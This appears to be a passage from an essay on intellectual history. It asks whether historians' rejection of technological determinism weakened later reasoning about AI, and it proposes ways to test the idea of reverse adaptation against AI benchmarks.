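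Military history is a useful comparison because, as Walton points out, military historians generally avoided the concept of determinism while historians of technology argued about it for half a century. Military historians could have developed a theory of how weapons technology reinforces itself without much fear of being called determinists, but Walton's warning about their unnoticed determinism suggests that they did not. Economists did produce testable models, but they already had suitable mathematics and data, so their success does not show what sociologists would have done if they had felt freer to try.

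These comparisons suggest that rejecting determinism weakened later reasoning about AI only slightly, but they cannot rule out a larger effect, since a single good book might have changed the field. Researchers could learn more by asking people who write about AI what they have read, and whether colleagues or reviewers discouraged them from making claims about feedback. They could also test the older ideas. Reverse adaptation implies, for example, that AI companies will gradually lose interest in abilities that no benchmark measures. If scholars correctly predicted which abilities those would be, they would have good evidence that their field had neglected something useful.
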